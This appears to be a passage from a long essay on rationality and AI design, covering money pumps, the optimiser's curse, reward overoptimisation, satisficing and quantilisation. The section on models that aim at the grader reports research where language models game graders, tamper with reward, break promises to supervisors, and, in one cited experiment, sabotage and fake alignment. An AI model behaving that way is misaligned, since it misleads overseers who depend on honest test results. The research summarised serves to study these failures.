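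Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, argues that people face such problems all the time. He cites a review of scheduling problems that classed 84% as intractable and 9% as tractable, with the rest unknown. Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, are a standard tool for probabilistic reasoning. Both exact and approximate inference in these networks are NP-hard.

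Gigerenzer adds that even the completeness axiom is hard to check. Someone checking that they had a preference between every two of the ten websites that existed in 1992 would have needed 45 comparisons. For the billion or so websites of 2016, they would have needed about 10¹⁸. This example overstates the difficulty, because a program that gives each website a score satisfies the axiom without comparing any two directly, although it is hard to make the scores reflect anything that matters.

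Supporters of heuristics have long counted the intractability of ideal rationality in their favour, since anyone can follow a simple rule. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Demons of Ecological Rationality* that finding the right heuristic is intractable too. A heuristic succeeds only in an environment that it fits, so evolution, learning or a designer must first find one that does.

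Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, restate the theorem and extend it. They describe an environment as a list of situations. In each situation some events occur and others do not, and some of the available actions are satisfactory. A toolbox contains a limited number of short rules, each of which checks a few events in order and acts on the first one that applies. A further rule of the same kind chooses which of them to use. The toolbox's ecological rationality is

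er = (situations in which it selects a satisfactory action) ÷ (all situations).

Finding a toolbox that reaches a given minimum is NP-hard, even if the minimum is very low, as long as it is above zero.

A caretaker faces a similar problem with an alarm panel of 200 lamps, where every possible fault lights some of them. The caretaker should call an engineer if there is a fault and do nothing otherwise, but can watch only ten lamps. The rule "call if one of my ten lamps is lit" is easy to follow, but choosing the ten is hard because each fault has to light at least one of them, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible choices. In their proof, Rich and colleagues use a similar puzzle about networks, called Dominating Set, which is NP-hard. They show that a fast method for finding toolboxes would also solve that puzzle.

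The search for a good toolbox remains hard even if one is guaranteed to exist, or if there are only two possible actions. It also remains hard if the agent starts with a good toolbox and the environment changes by a single event, because such a small change can require rebuilding the whole toolbox. An agent that improves its rules in small steps may therefore get stuck with a bad set.

These proofs concern the worst possible environments, and real ones may be easier. Rich and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that supporters of heuristics should then specify which features make the search easier. A Bayesian can make the same objection, because the proofs about Bayesian networks also concern worst cases. A judge can learn a good ranking of cues for take-the-best from a few examples, but nothing guarantees that take-the-best is the right rule for the judge's environment. Intractability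 therefore favours heuristics less clearly than their supporters had assumed.

The choice between a classically rational agent and one built from heuristics affects when the work has to be done. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) points out that a classically rational agent is easy to specify. A short program can list every action and its possible outcomes and pick the best, but it would take far too long to run. A mind built from well-chosen heuristics runs quickly but is intractable to find. AI developers can similarly use more computation in training so that the finished system needs less for each answer. If the intractability proofs apply to training as well, no tractable training method can guarantee a good fit to every environment.

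### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Resource-rational analysis*, take a middle position. They keep the idea of an optimum, but apply it to the method of deciding instead of the decision. For a given mind and environment, the best heuristic h* is

h* = argmax { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)] }, taken over all h in H.

H is the set of heuristics this mind can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the judgement or choice the heuristic produces. The second is the expected utility lost by using it, where t is the time it takes, ρ is the amount of mental resources it ties up, and λ is the value of those resources, per unit of time, for other purposes.

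Suppose a booking tool can choose a hotel in two ways. A quick rule takes one second and finds hotels worth 70 points to the traveller on average, while a full search takes 20 seconds and finds hotels worth 74. If each second takes half a point off the score, the rule scores 69.5 and the search 64, so the tool should use the rule. If each second takes off only a tenth of a point, the search scores higher, at 72 to 69.9. Faster computers therefore strengthen the case for searching. But if there were a less-is-more effect, and the full search found hotels worth only 68 points, the rule would be better even with no deduction for time.

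The idea came from AI research, where it is called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. A real machine can meet this standard, unlike the one set by the ideal agent.

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Pachur object that optimisation becomes "more demanding mathematically with each constraint added". Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do not solve the optimisation problem themselves, because evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good methods for most decisions. But Rich and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding resource-rational minds is also intractable.

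The equation also takes the environment as known. Lieder and Griffiths's version for agents with limited information averages over the environments the agent might be in. The agent, or its designer, then needs a prior over environments, which again raises the difficulty of finding the right one. Lieder and Griffiths describe resource rationality as a method for turning assumptions about people's limits into exact models of how they think, and do not claim that it is a new norm for judging people.

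The argument about priors therefore gives AI developers a standard for evaluating methods. When a simple rule beats an elaborate method, a developer can ask what assumption about the environment the rule relies on, and test whether a weaker version of that assumption would do better. But the argument does not show that developers should build something resembling an ideal Bayesian agent, because the best program a particular machine can run may still be a heuristic.

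### A money pump with prices

The argument from exploitation applies even if nobody knows the right prior. Suppose that Ana prefers the heater to the pump, the pump to the tent and the tent to the heater, and will pay €1 to exchange any of them for one she prefers. She owns the heater. A trader offers her three exchanges:

1. She gives up the heater and €1 for the tent.
2. She gives up the tent and €1 for the pump.
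3. She gives up the pump and €1 for the heater.

She likes each exchange, but ends up with the heater she started with and €3 less. After ten rounds she has lost €30. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Writers on AI safety have used such examples to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that an agent will sometimes accept a sure loss unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Since advanced AI will not accept sure losses, they conclude, it will act as if it maximises expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents circular preferences as one case in a large family of "coherence theorems". Yudkowsky does not claim that these theorems determine what an agent should want.

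Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the most careful version of the argument. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and he finds the money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling. His claim is about how agents should choose, so a prediction about AI also needs evidence about how AI systems will actually choose.

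*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online forum post, objects that the standard money pump works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. Suppose Ana knows about all three offers and reasons backwards. If she ever owns the pump, she will pay to get the heater back, so accepting the second exchange would leave her with the heater and €3 less than she started with. She would rather keep the tent, so she makes the first exchange and stops. She has paid €1 for something she prefers to the heater, so nobody has exploited her.

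But a cleverer trader can exploit her foresight. This time Ana starts with nothing, and the trader tells her the whole sequence of offers in advance:

1. She can buy the heater now for €1, or wait.
2. If she waits, she can have the pump for free, or wait again.
3. If she waits again, she can have either the heater or the tent for free.

Ana again reasons backwards. At the last step she would choose the tent, because she prefers it to the heater. At the second step she would therefore be choosing between the pump and the tent, and would take the pump. So at the first step she is in effect choosing between the heater for €1 and the pump for free. She prefers the heater by more than €1, so she pays, although she could have had the heater for free by waiting twice.

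Ana could avoid the loss by deciding at the start to wait for the free heater and keeping to that plan. But at the last step she would have to take the heater when she would rather have the tent. Philosophers call keeping to a plan in this way resolute choice, and Gustafsson devotes a section of his book to arguing against it. Whether or not he is right, an agent with circular preferences must sometimes either accept a loss or act against its own preferences.

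### Options that an agent cannot rank

An agent can avoid circular preferences without being an expected utility maximiser. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the prediction about AI fails at its first step, because no theorem states that every agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to a sure loss. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not mention losses. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can lose money through a set of bets, but they constrain its probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

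Thornley's main target is the completeness axiom, which allows an agent to be indifferent between two options but rules out what Thornley calls preferential gaps. In both cases the agent has no preference between the options, but an indifferent agent will prefer one if it is improved slightly. Most people are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, and will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if the egg comes with an extra dollar.

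Agents with gaps can also be money-pumped. Suppose Ana owns the egg and a trader offers her the album in exchange. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. She has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she may accept again. She then has the egg she started with and one dollar less.

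This argument is weak because Ana's preferences permit both trades but require neither. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything she considers worse than something she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up the egg, she will keep the album rather than accept the egg minus a dollar. She loses nothing by her own standards, because she never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Ana can therefore protect herself without overriding a preference, which an agent with circular preferences cannot do.

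Thornley shows that this policy blocks every money pump for completeness if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences. To see why transitivity matters, suppose Ana prefers the egg to a painting and the painting to the album, but has a gap between the egg and the album. Offered the egg or the album for free, she may take the album. She might then pay a dollar to swap the album for the painting, and another to swap the painting for the egg she could have had for nothing. Following the policy would have meant refusing the painting, even though she preferred it to the album. So an agent that leaves some options unranked still has to rank the others consistently.

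Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences. If the money pump for completeness fails, those arguments do not apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. They might be repairable, but the theorems alone do not establish the conclusion.

Thornley's policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down. That is easy for one person with three objects, but it may be harder for an AI service that runs as thousands of copies. If one copy gives up the egg for the album and another, with no record of that trade, pays a dollar to get the egg back, the service has lost a dollar even though neither copy has broken the rule. Its developer could give the copies a shared record, or could adopt complete preferences for convenience by ranking all the options in advance.

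Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest conclusion that coherence arguments identify a pressure on AI systems. This version can survive Thornley's objection, because losses give agents and their developers a reason to remove circular preferences even if some agents never become expected utility maximisers. The strength of this pressure depends on how often inconsistency actually leads to losses.

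### Looking for the losses

In 2016 Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig reviewed the literature to see whether inconsistent preferences cost people money. According to Gigerenzer's summary, they found more than 100 studies of intransitive preferences, none of which showed a person becoming a money pump. They also found over 1,000 articles on preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how a researcher asks. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people money. Once people received financial feedback, or other traders began to exploit the reversals, the reversals and their costs mostly disappeared.

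Other studies cited by Gigerenzer suggest that consistency may not be a sign of good judgement. In one, people who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more than people who did not. In another, Berg and colleagues asked 133 economists about screening for prostate cancer. The economists who gave consistent probabilities did not have more accurate beliefs than the others, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

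This evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence of harm does not show that inconsistency is harmless, and researchers have hardly looked, with four tests among 1,000 articles. Participants could also learn or stop trading, which is a good defence against a money pump. Their inconsistency faded when it began to cost them money, as Grace's idea of a pressure predicts.

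People's circumstances also protect them. Few shopkeepers know a customer's preferences well enough to spot a cycle in them, and most customers would notice if they bought the same heater three times. An AI agent that trades all day with other programs has less protection. Anyone with access to a copy can ask it millions of questions in private, find its inconsistencies and exploit them. Evidence from humans is therefore a poor guide to how much inconsistency would harm such a system, but it does count against treating every inconsistent human choice as a mistake that an AI should correct.

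### Are AI preferences becoming more consistent?

If there is a pressure towards consistency, we might expect more capable models to be more consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and tested whether a single set of utilities could explain the answers. The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Larger models also gave firmer answers and had fewer circular preferences, with almost none in the largest. Tak and colleagues' results for models that reason at length also support this expectation.

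Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also report that larger models score higher. They test a much wider range of abilities, using material from logic puzzles and cognitive biases to questionnaires on self-reflection and the control of emotions. They used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 2. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a model tends to give the answers researchers count as rational, but not that its preferences are consistent. In one-shot games, they even count refusing to cooperate as the rational choice.

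The trend towards consistent choices is clear, but it is not yet evidence of complete preferences. When researchers require a model to pick one of two outcomes, its answer cannot show a gap in its preferences. A utility function fitted to evenly split answers will treat the two outcomes as equally good, although the model may be unable to rank them. Thornley's example suggests a better test, which is to improve one outcome slightly and ask again. An indifferent model should switch firmly to the improved option, while a model with a gap should stay divided. The improvement should not be too small, because a noisy model may not react to it.

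The trend also does not show that losses are the cause. Developers do not usually train language models by making them trade with someone who exploits their inconsistencies. The models may be learning regular patterns of preference from human writing, or from training that rewards stable answers. The cause affects how far the trend will go. A system that learns only to avoid losses could keep the gaps in its preferences and follow Thornley's policy, whereas one trained to give a firm answer to every comparison may end up without gaps.

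Consistency is a useful but limited standard for evaluating an agent. Circular preferences in a purchasing agent are worth fixing, because another program could exploit them to drain its budget. But an agent that leaves two options unranked may need no repair, and ranking them may commit it to an order that neither the developer nor the user chose. The argument from exploitation therefore does not establish that developers should build expected utility maximisers. Consistency also does not protect against a bad objective, since a recommender can be perfectly consistent in pursuing time spent on the platform.

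## When optimising hard does worse than settling for less

An agent can be wrong about its goal, as the recommender is, or about the world, as the delivery drone was. Such mistakes tend to do more damage when the agent searches thoroughly for the best option, because the option that looks best is often the one the agent is most wrong about.

An option is optimal if it gives the best result when the agent's model is right. It is robust if it gives an acceptable result across many ways the model could be wrong. Suppose a booking tool has to get a traveller to a wedding. It can choose a tight rail connection, a loose one or an overnight coach, and the scores below show how well each trip would turn out for her.

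| Trip | Trains on time | Trains 20 minutes late | A train cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight connection | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Loose connection | 80 | 75 | 40 |
| Overnight coach | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The tight connection is optimal if the tool treats the timetable as accurate. But for a traveller who needs a score of at least 70, the loose connection is more robust, because it still scores at least 70 when the trains are late.

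Either connection can have the higher expected utility, depending on the probabilities. If the three columns have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the tight connection averages 91.6 and the loose one 78.8. If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the tight connection averages 66 and the loose one 74.5. A maximiser with accurate probabilities therefore picks the loose connection when delays are common enough. But if the tool uses the first set of probabilities when the second is accurate, it picks the tight connection, which averages 66 instead of the predicted 91.6.

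### The optimiser's curse

That tool was too optimistic about trains in general, but even an agent whose estimates are right on average will tend to overrate the option it chooses. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named and analysed this effect. Every estimate contains some error, and the highest estimate usually belongs to an option whose error is in its favour. In the paper's simplest case, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

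With 100 such options, the highest-rated one appears to be worth about 2.5, although all of them are worth nothing. Choosing it does no harm in itself, but an agent that pays 2 for it loses 2.

Now suppose the true values also vary, following a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Each estimate is a true value plus an error, so the estimates have a variance of two and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 estimates is now about 3.5 on average (2.5 × 1.41). Half of the variance comes from the true values, so the true value of that option is on average half its estimate, or about 1.8.

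A Bayesian agent can predict this. If the true values have mean zero and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the expected value of an option with estimate v is

E[value | v] = v × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

When the true values and the estimation errors both have a variance of one, the agent halves every estimate. It expects 1.8 from the option with the highest estimate and gets 1.8 on average. An agent that wrongly believes the true values have a variance of nine multiplies every estimate by 0.9. It expects about 3.2 from the same option but still gets 1.8 on average.

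Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". In their 2007 correction to the paper's simulations, the disappointment still shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the chosen option is then more often the best one. A statistician notes in a blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that Smith and Winkler's method is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from the data. To do this, an agent has to know how large its errors are. For example, if its estimates have a variance of two and it knows that its errors have a variance of one, it can work out that the true values have a variance of one.

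The adjustment can also change which option the agent chooses. Suppose one hotel has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of one, and another has an estimate of 4, based on a single review, with an error variance of nine. If true values have a mean of zero and a variance of one, the first hotel's expected value is 1.5 and the second's is 0.4. An agent that took the estimates at face value would book the second hotel, even though its expected value is lower.

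The optimiser's curse is therefore a reason to distrust high estimates, but not by itself a reason to search less. On average, a random option is worth nothing, the best-looking of 100 is worth 1.8, and the best-looking of 1,000 is worth about 2.3. A wider search does worse only if the errors are of a more troublesome kind.

### When a better search gives a worse result

Errors in the goal are often of that kind. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. Time spent on the platform, the recommender's measure, is an example.

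Optimising hard can do worse than settling for less when the target leaves out things people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an agent with limited resources whose objective covers only some of the things its user cares about. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for indefinite optimisation of that objective to make the user's utility arbitrarily low.

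Suppose a household robot has ten hours a day for cleaning and gardening. Its owner values c hours of cleaning and g hours of gardening at ln c + ln g, so the first minutes of each matter most, but the robot's objective includes only cleaning. It starts with two hours of cleaning and eight of gardening, for a utility of 2.77. Moving to five hours of each raises the owner's utility to 3.22, so the objective seems to be working. At nine hours of cleaning, utility falls to 2.20. At 9.9 hours it is −0.01, and it falls without limit as gardening approaches zero. A real owner's loss would be finite, but it could still be much larger than the early gain.

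A goal can also be wrong because it rewards a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small mistake of this kind can have severe consequences. Suppose an agent maximises its average reward per step. Reaching its proper goal gives a reward of 100 but sends the agent back to a state that takes about 1,000 steps to leave, so pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of 5 for each step spent in an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent will get more reward by staying there and never reaching the goal.

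The size of rare errors matters too. Suppose an agent's scores are exact, except that a glitch gives one option in 1,000, at random, a score of 50 regardless of its true value. True values again follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance one, and the agent picks the option with the highest score.

| Options searched | Chance of at least one glitch | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
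| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | about 0 |

The agent that searches 10,000 options does no better than one that chooses at random, because it almost always finds a glitch.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how heavy-tailed errors in the reward affect reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually restrain this training with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original's. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty can make the trained model arbitrarily useful. But if they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The errors looked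 light-tailed in the existing reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, though they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines the extreme case, in which a highly capable agent pursues a fixed objective defined only by outcomes. An untrained robot given random instructions for its joints falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that score highest. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent can pursue an objective safely only if the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe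 and still gives valuable results.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. Almost all possible outcomes must be much worse than the present, and the agent must be able to steer towards the ones its objective favours. The objective must also stay fixed, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that letting the user update it over time can lead to better outcomes. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason for concern about an agent that nobody can correct than about one whose developers notice the harm and can correct it.

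### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers have measured this effect in language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, or select the highest-scoring answers from a sample. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, so they could compare the trained reward model's scores (the proxy) with the gold scores it was meant to predict. As they optimised answers against the proxy, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then stalled or fell.

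In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The pattern remained after they corrected for answer length, which models often exploit.

More data postpones the decline, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers, then varied how many of these the proxy could choose from. Their theory puts the achievable gain at roughly

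√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is well below log M, the developer is giving up improvements that the data could support. If it is well above, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so under this formula it raises the best achievable gain by only about 41%.

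For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line in M explained only 57%, which is strong evidence against gains growing in proportion to data. The gold standard is itself a model, so these experiments show how well one model can learn another's preferences. People's preferences may be harder to learn.

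### Models that aim at the grader

In those experiments, the developers did the optimising and the proxy was a separate program. Training can also produce a model that itself aims at the proxy. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four games with loopholes, including flawed metrics and chances to tamper with the reward. During reinforcement learning, the models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to.

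A model might learn a trick that works on one test, or learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call the more general tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

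Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish without it.

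One experiment compared versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did.

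The same trend appeared for harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. In a separate experiment, training models to cheat on tests increased their average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

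Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy mathematical model, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for one coding test earns reward only on that test, but working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. Developers often add variety to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, but if the hypothesis is right, this also makes reward-seeking more likely. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test such arguments quantitatively. Their mathematical framework measures which training pressures make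 a trait more common, and they checked it on real training pipelines.

How far the damage spreads is less clear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also engaged in sabotage and pretended to be aligned. In a later reproduction, open models reliably learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour less consistently. If a model games its grader, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave when it thinks nobody is grading, though it is not necessarily hostile to people in general.

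### Robust satisficing

If hard optimisation is risky, a designer can build an agent that follows a different rule. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso defend robust satisficing in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010). A robust satisficer decides what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that will deliver it under the widest range of conditions, whereas Simon's house-hunter accepts the first good-enough house to save effort. An option's robustness is the largest error in the agent's estimates at which the result would still be acceptable.

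Their main example is a student who wants to study field biology and has to choose between Brown and Swarthmore. Suppose Brown has three relevant biologists and Swarthmore has one. If the student needs at least one, Brown can lose two and still be satisfactory, while Swarthmore cannot lose any. The student can see this without estimating how likely any of the biologists is to leave.

The rule differs from minimax, which picks the option with the best worst case. In the wedding example, minimax always picks the coach. A robust satisficer who needs a score of only 50 also picks the coach, which scores at least that in every column. One who needs 70 picks the loose connection, which tolerates a 20-minute delay, and one who needs 90 has to pick the tight connection, the only option that ever scores that high. Demanding a better result usually means accepting less protection against error.

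The rule guarantees an acceptable result as long as the errors stay within the option's robustness, but the agent gives up the chance of something better. The traveller on the loose connection, for example, loses 20 points whenever the trains run on time. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and a bad choice can make the rule reckless.

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2021) ask whether robust satisficing owes its appeal to the probabilities it is meant to avoid. It is reassuring that a choice would still be good enough after two biologists left because losing two seems less likely than losing one. If Brown were about to close its biology department, its larger staff would not be reassuring. So the rule does seem to need at least a rough judgement that small errors are more likely than large ones, although this is much easier than assigning a full set of probabilities.

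Robust satisficing also does little to help when the goal is wrong. A recommender system that uses it to keep users on the platform for at least an hour a day may choose the most addictive material, because that material meets the target under the widest range of conditions.

### Quantilisation

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for cases where an AI's goal is wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective does not count crashing the market as a harm. Human traders rarely crash markets, so their ordinary behaviour contains information about safety that the AI's objective leaves out.

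A quantiliser uses that information in three steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as the trades that competent people make and how often they make them.
2. Rank these actions by the objective, and keep the top fraction q.
3. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to how common the actions were in the base distribution.

If q is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among people. It follows that, for any cost that is never negative,

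expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

If one human trade in a million triggers a crash, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's trades will. This limit holds even if the designer does not know which trades are dangerous. A maximiser has no such limit, because it will always choose the trade that triggers a crash if that trade scores highest on its objective.

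In the earlier example with glitches, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of options chooses a glitch 10% of the time. Its choices have an average true value of about 2.4, slightly higher than in any row of the table. But if it samples from the top 0.1%, almost all of those options are glitches and the average falls to about zero. The designer therefore needs some idea of how common the dangerous actions are.

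Quantilisation limits rare disasters more strictly than a KL penalty does. Suppose that one in a billion of the original model's answers exploits a flaw in the reward. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 from the original. A quantiliser with q at 1% has a much larger divergence, about 4.6, but at most one in ten million of its answers exploits the flaw.

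A quantiliser gives up any achievement that people almost never manage. If the true values of actions follow a bell curve and the scores are accurate, the top 1% of actions average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 averages about 3.9. A quantiliser trained on today's doctors would be unlikely to discover a cure that none of them has come close to trying.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If people's usual behaviour is already harmful, the quantiliser may be up to 1/q times as harmful. The limit weakens over a series of choices. If a disaster requires three unusual moves in a row, and the agent quantilises each move separately with q at 10%, the disaster can become up to 1,000 times as likely. Quantilising whole plans avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over plans, which is harder to get.

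### Would an ideal agent be cautious already?

Defenders of ideal rationality can reply that none of these failures involves an ideal agent. An agent that is unsure of its estimates should shrink them. One that is unsure of its goal should avoid extreme actions, and may also have a reason to accept correction.

The mathematics supports this reply when the agent's prior is correct. Aouad and colleagues show in an appendix that if a proxy gives each answer its correct expected reward given the data, the average proxy score equals the average true reward, however the answers are chosen. Optimising such a proxy harder could never make the expected result worse. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore indicates that their reward models did not give answers their correct expected rewards.

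A roughly correct prior can also help. Suppose the household robot gives a 10% probability to its owner valuing the garden as much as the cleaning, and 90% to the owner valuing only the cleaning. It maximises ln c + 0.1 ln g, so it spends about 9.1 hours on cleaning and 0.9 on gardening. The owner's utility is then 2.11, which is far better than if the robot abandoned the garden, but worse than the 2.77 the owner had before the robot changed anything. If the robot gives the first hypothesis a probability of only 1%, utility falls to −0.02. Uncertainty about the goal prevents the worst outcome here, but the robot improves on the starting point only if it gives the correct hypothesis a substantial probability.

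The agent's beliefs about its own errors matter as much. An agent that assumes errors follow a bell curve will cut a glitched score of 50 to 25 and still choose that option. An agent that knows glitches occur will ignore the score, because the chance that the true value is even above 5 is less than one in a million.

So caution works when the agent considers the true goal and the main sources of error, and gives them probabilities that are not too small, but it fails when the designer has left them out. Schwartz and colleagues make a similar point about adding a term for risk to the utility function. The agent still has to estimate the risk from its best model, which may be wrong in ways nobody has thought of. They accept that the agent must stop somewhere and judge what it knows, and they recommend checking how large an error the resulting choice could survive.

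A designer can instead apply expected utility to the choice between systems. Suppose a maximiser would be worth 100 with a good prior and −1,000 with a bad one, while a quantiliser would be worth 60 and −10. The maximiser has the higher expected utility only if the chance of a bad prior is below about 4%. A designer who thinks the chance is higher has an expected-utility reason to build the quantiliser.

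## Rational choice and cooperation among people

The failures discussed so far involved an agent with a mistaken goal or belief. When results also depend on other people's choices, agents can avoid both mistakes and still do worse than people who reason less. Such cases test the premise that coming closer to ideal rationality also helps in social settings.

### Two dilemmas

Suppose it has snowed, and Ana and Ben must each decide whether to clear the other's path, without knowing what the other will do. Whoever clears a path loses 1 point for the effort, and the neighbour who uses it gains 3. The payoffs come from a game in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025).

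| | Ben clears | Ben stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana clears | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana −1, Ben 3 |
| Ana stays in | Ana 3, Ben −1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ben clears her path, Ana gets 2 by clearing his and 3 by staying in. If Ben stays in, she gets −1 by clearing and 0 by staying in. Either way, she gets one more point by staying in, so nothing she could learn about Ben's plans would change her choice. Ben can reason the same way, so two ideally rational neighbours who care only about their own points will both stay in and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by clearing each other's paths.

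This is a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

The economist Kaushik Basu described a related puzzle, the traveller's dilemma, in 1994. An airline has lost identical antiques belonging to two travellers and asks each to claim a value between €2 and €100. If the claims match, it pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, it pays the lower claimant the lower amount plus €2, and the higher claimant the lower amount minus €2. The travellers can't consult each other, so each has to guess what the other will claim:

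1. If both claim 100, each gets 100. But the best reply to a claim of 100 is 99, which pays 101.
2. The other traveller can work this out too. The best reply to 99 is 98, which pays 100.
3. The best reply to 98 is 97, and so on down to 2, where neither can go lower.

Both travellers end up with €2. This is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of claims from which neither traveller could gain by changing their claim alone.

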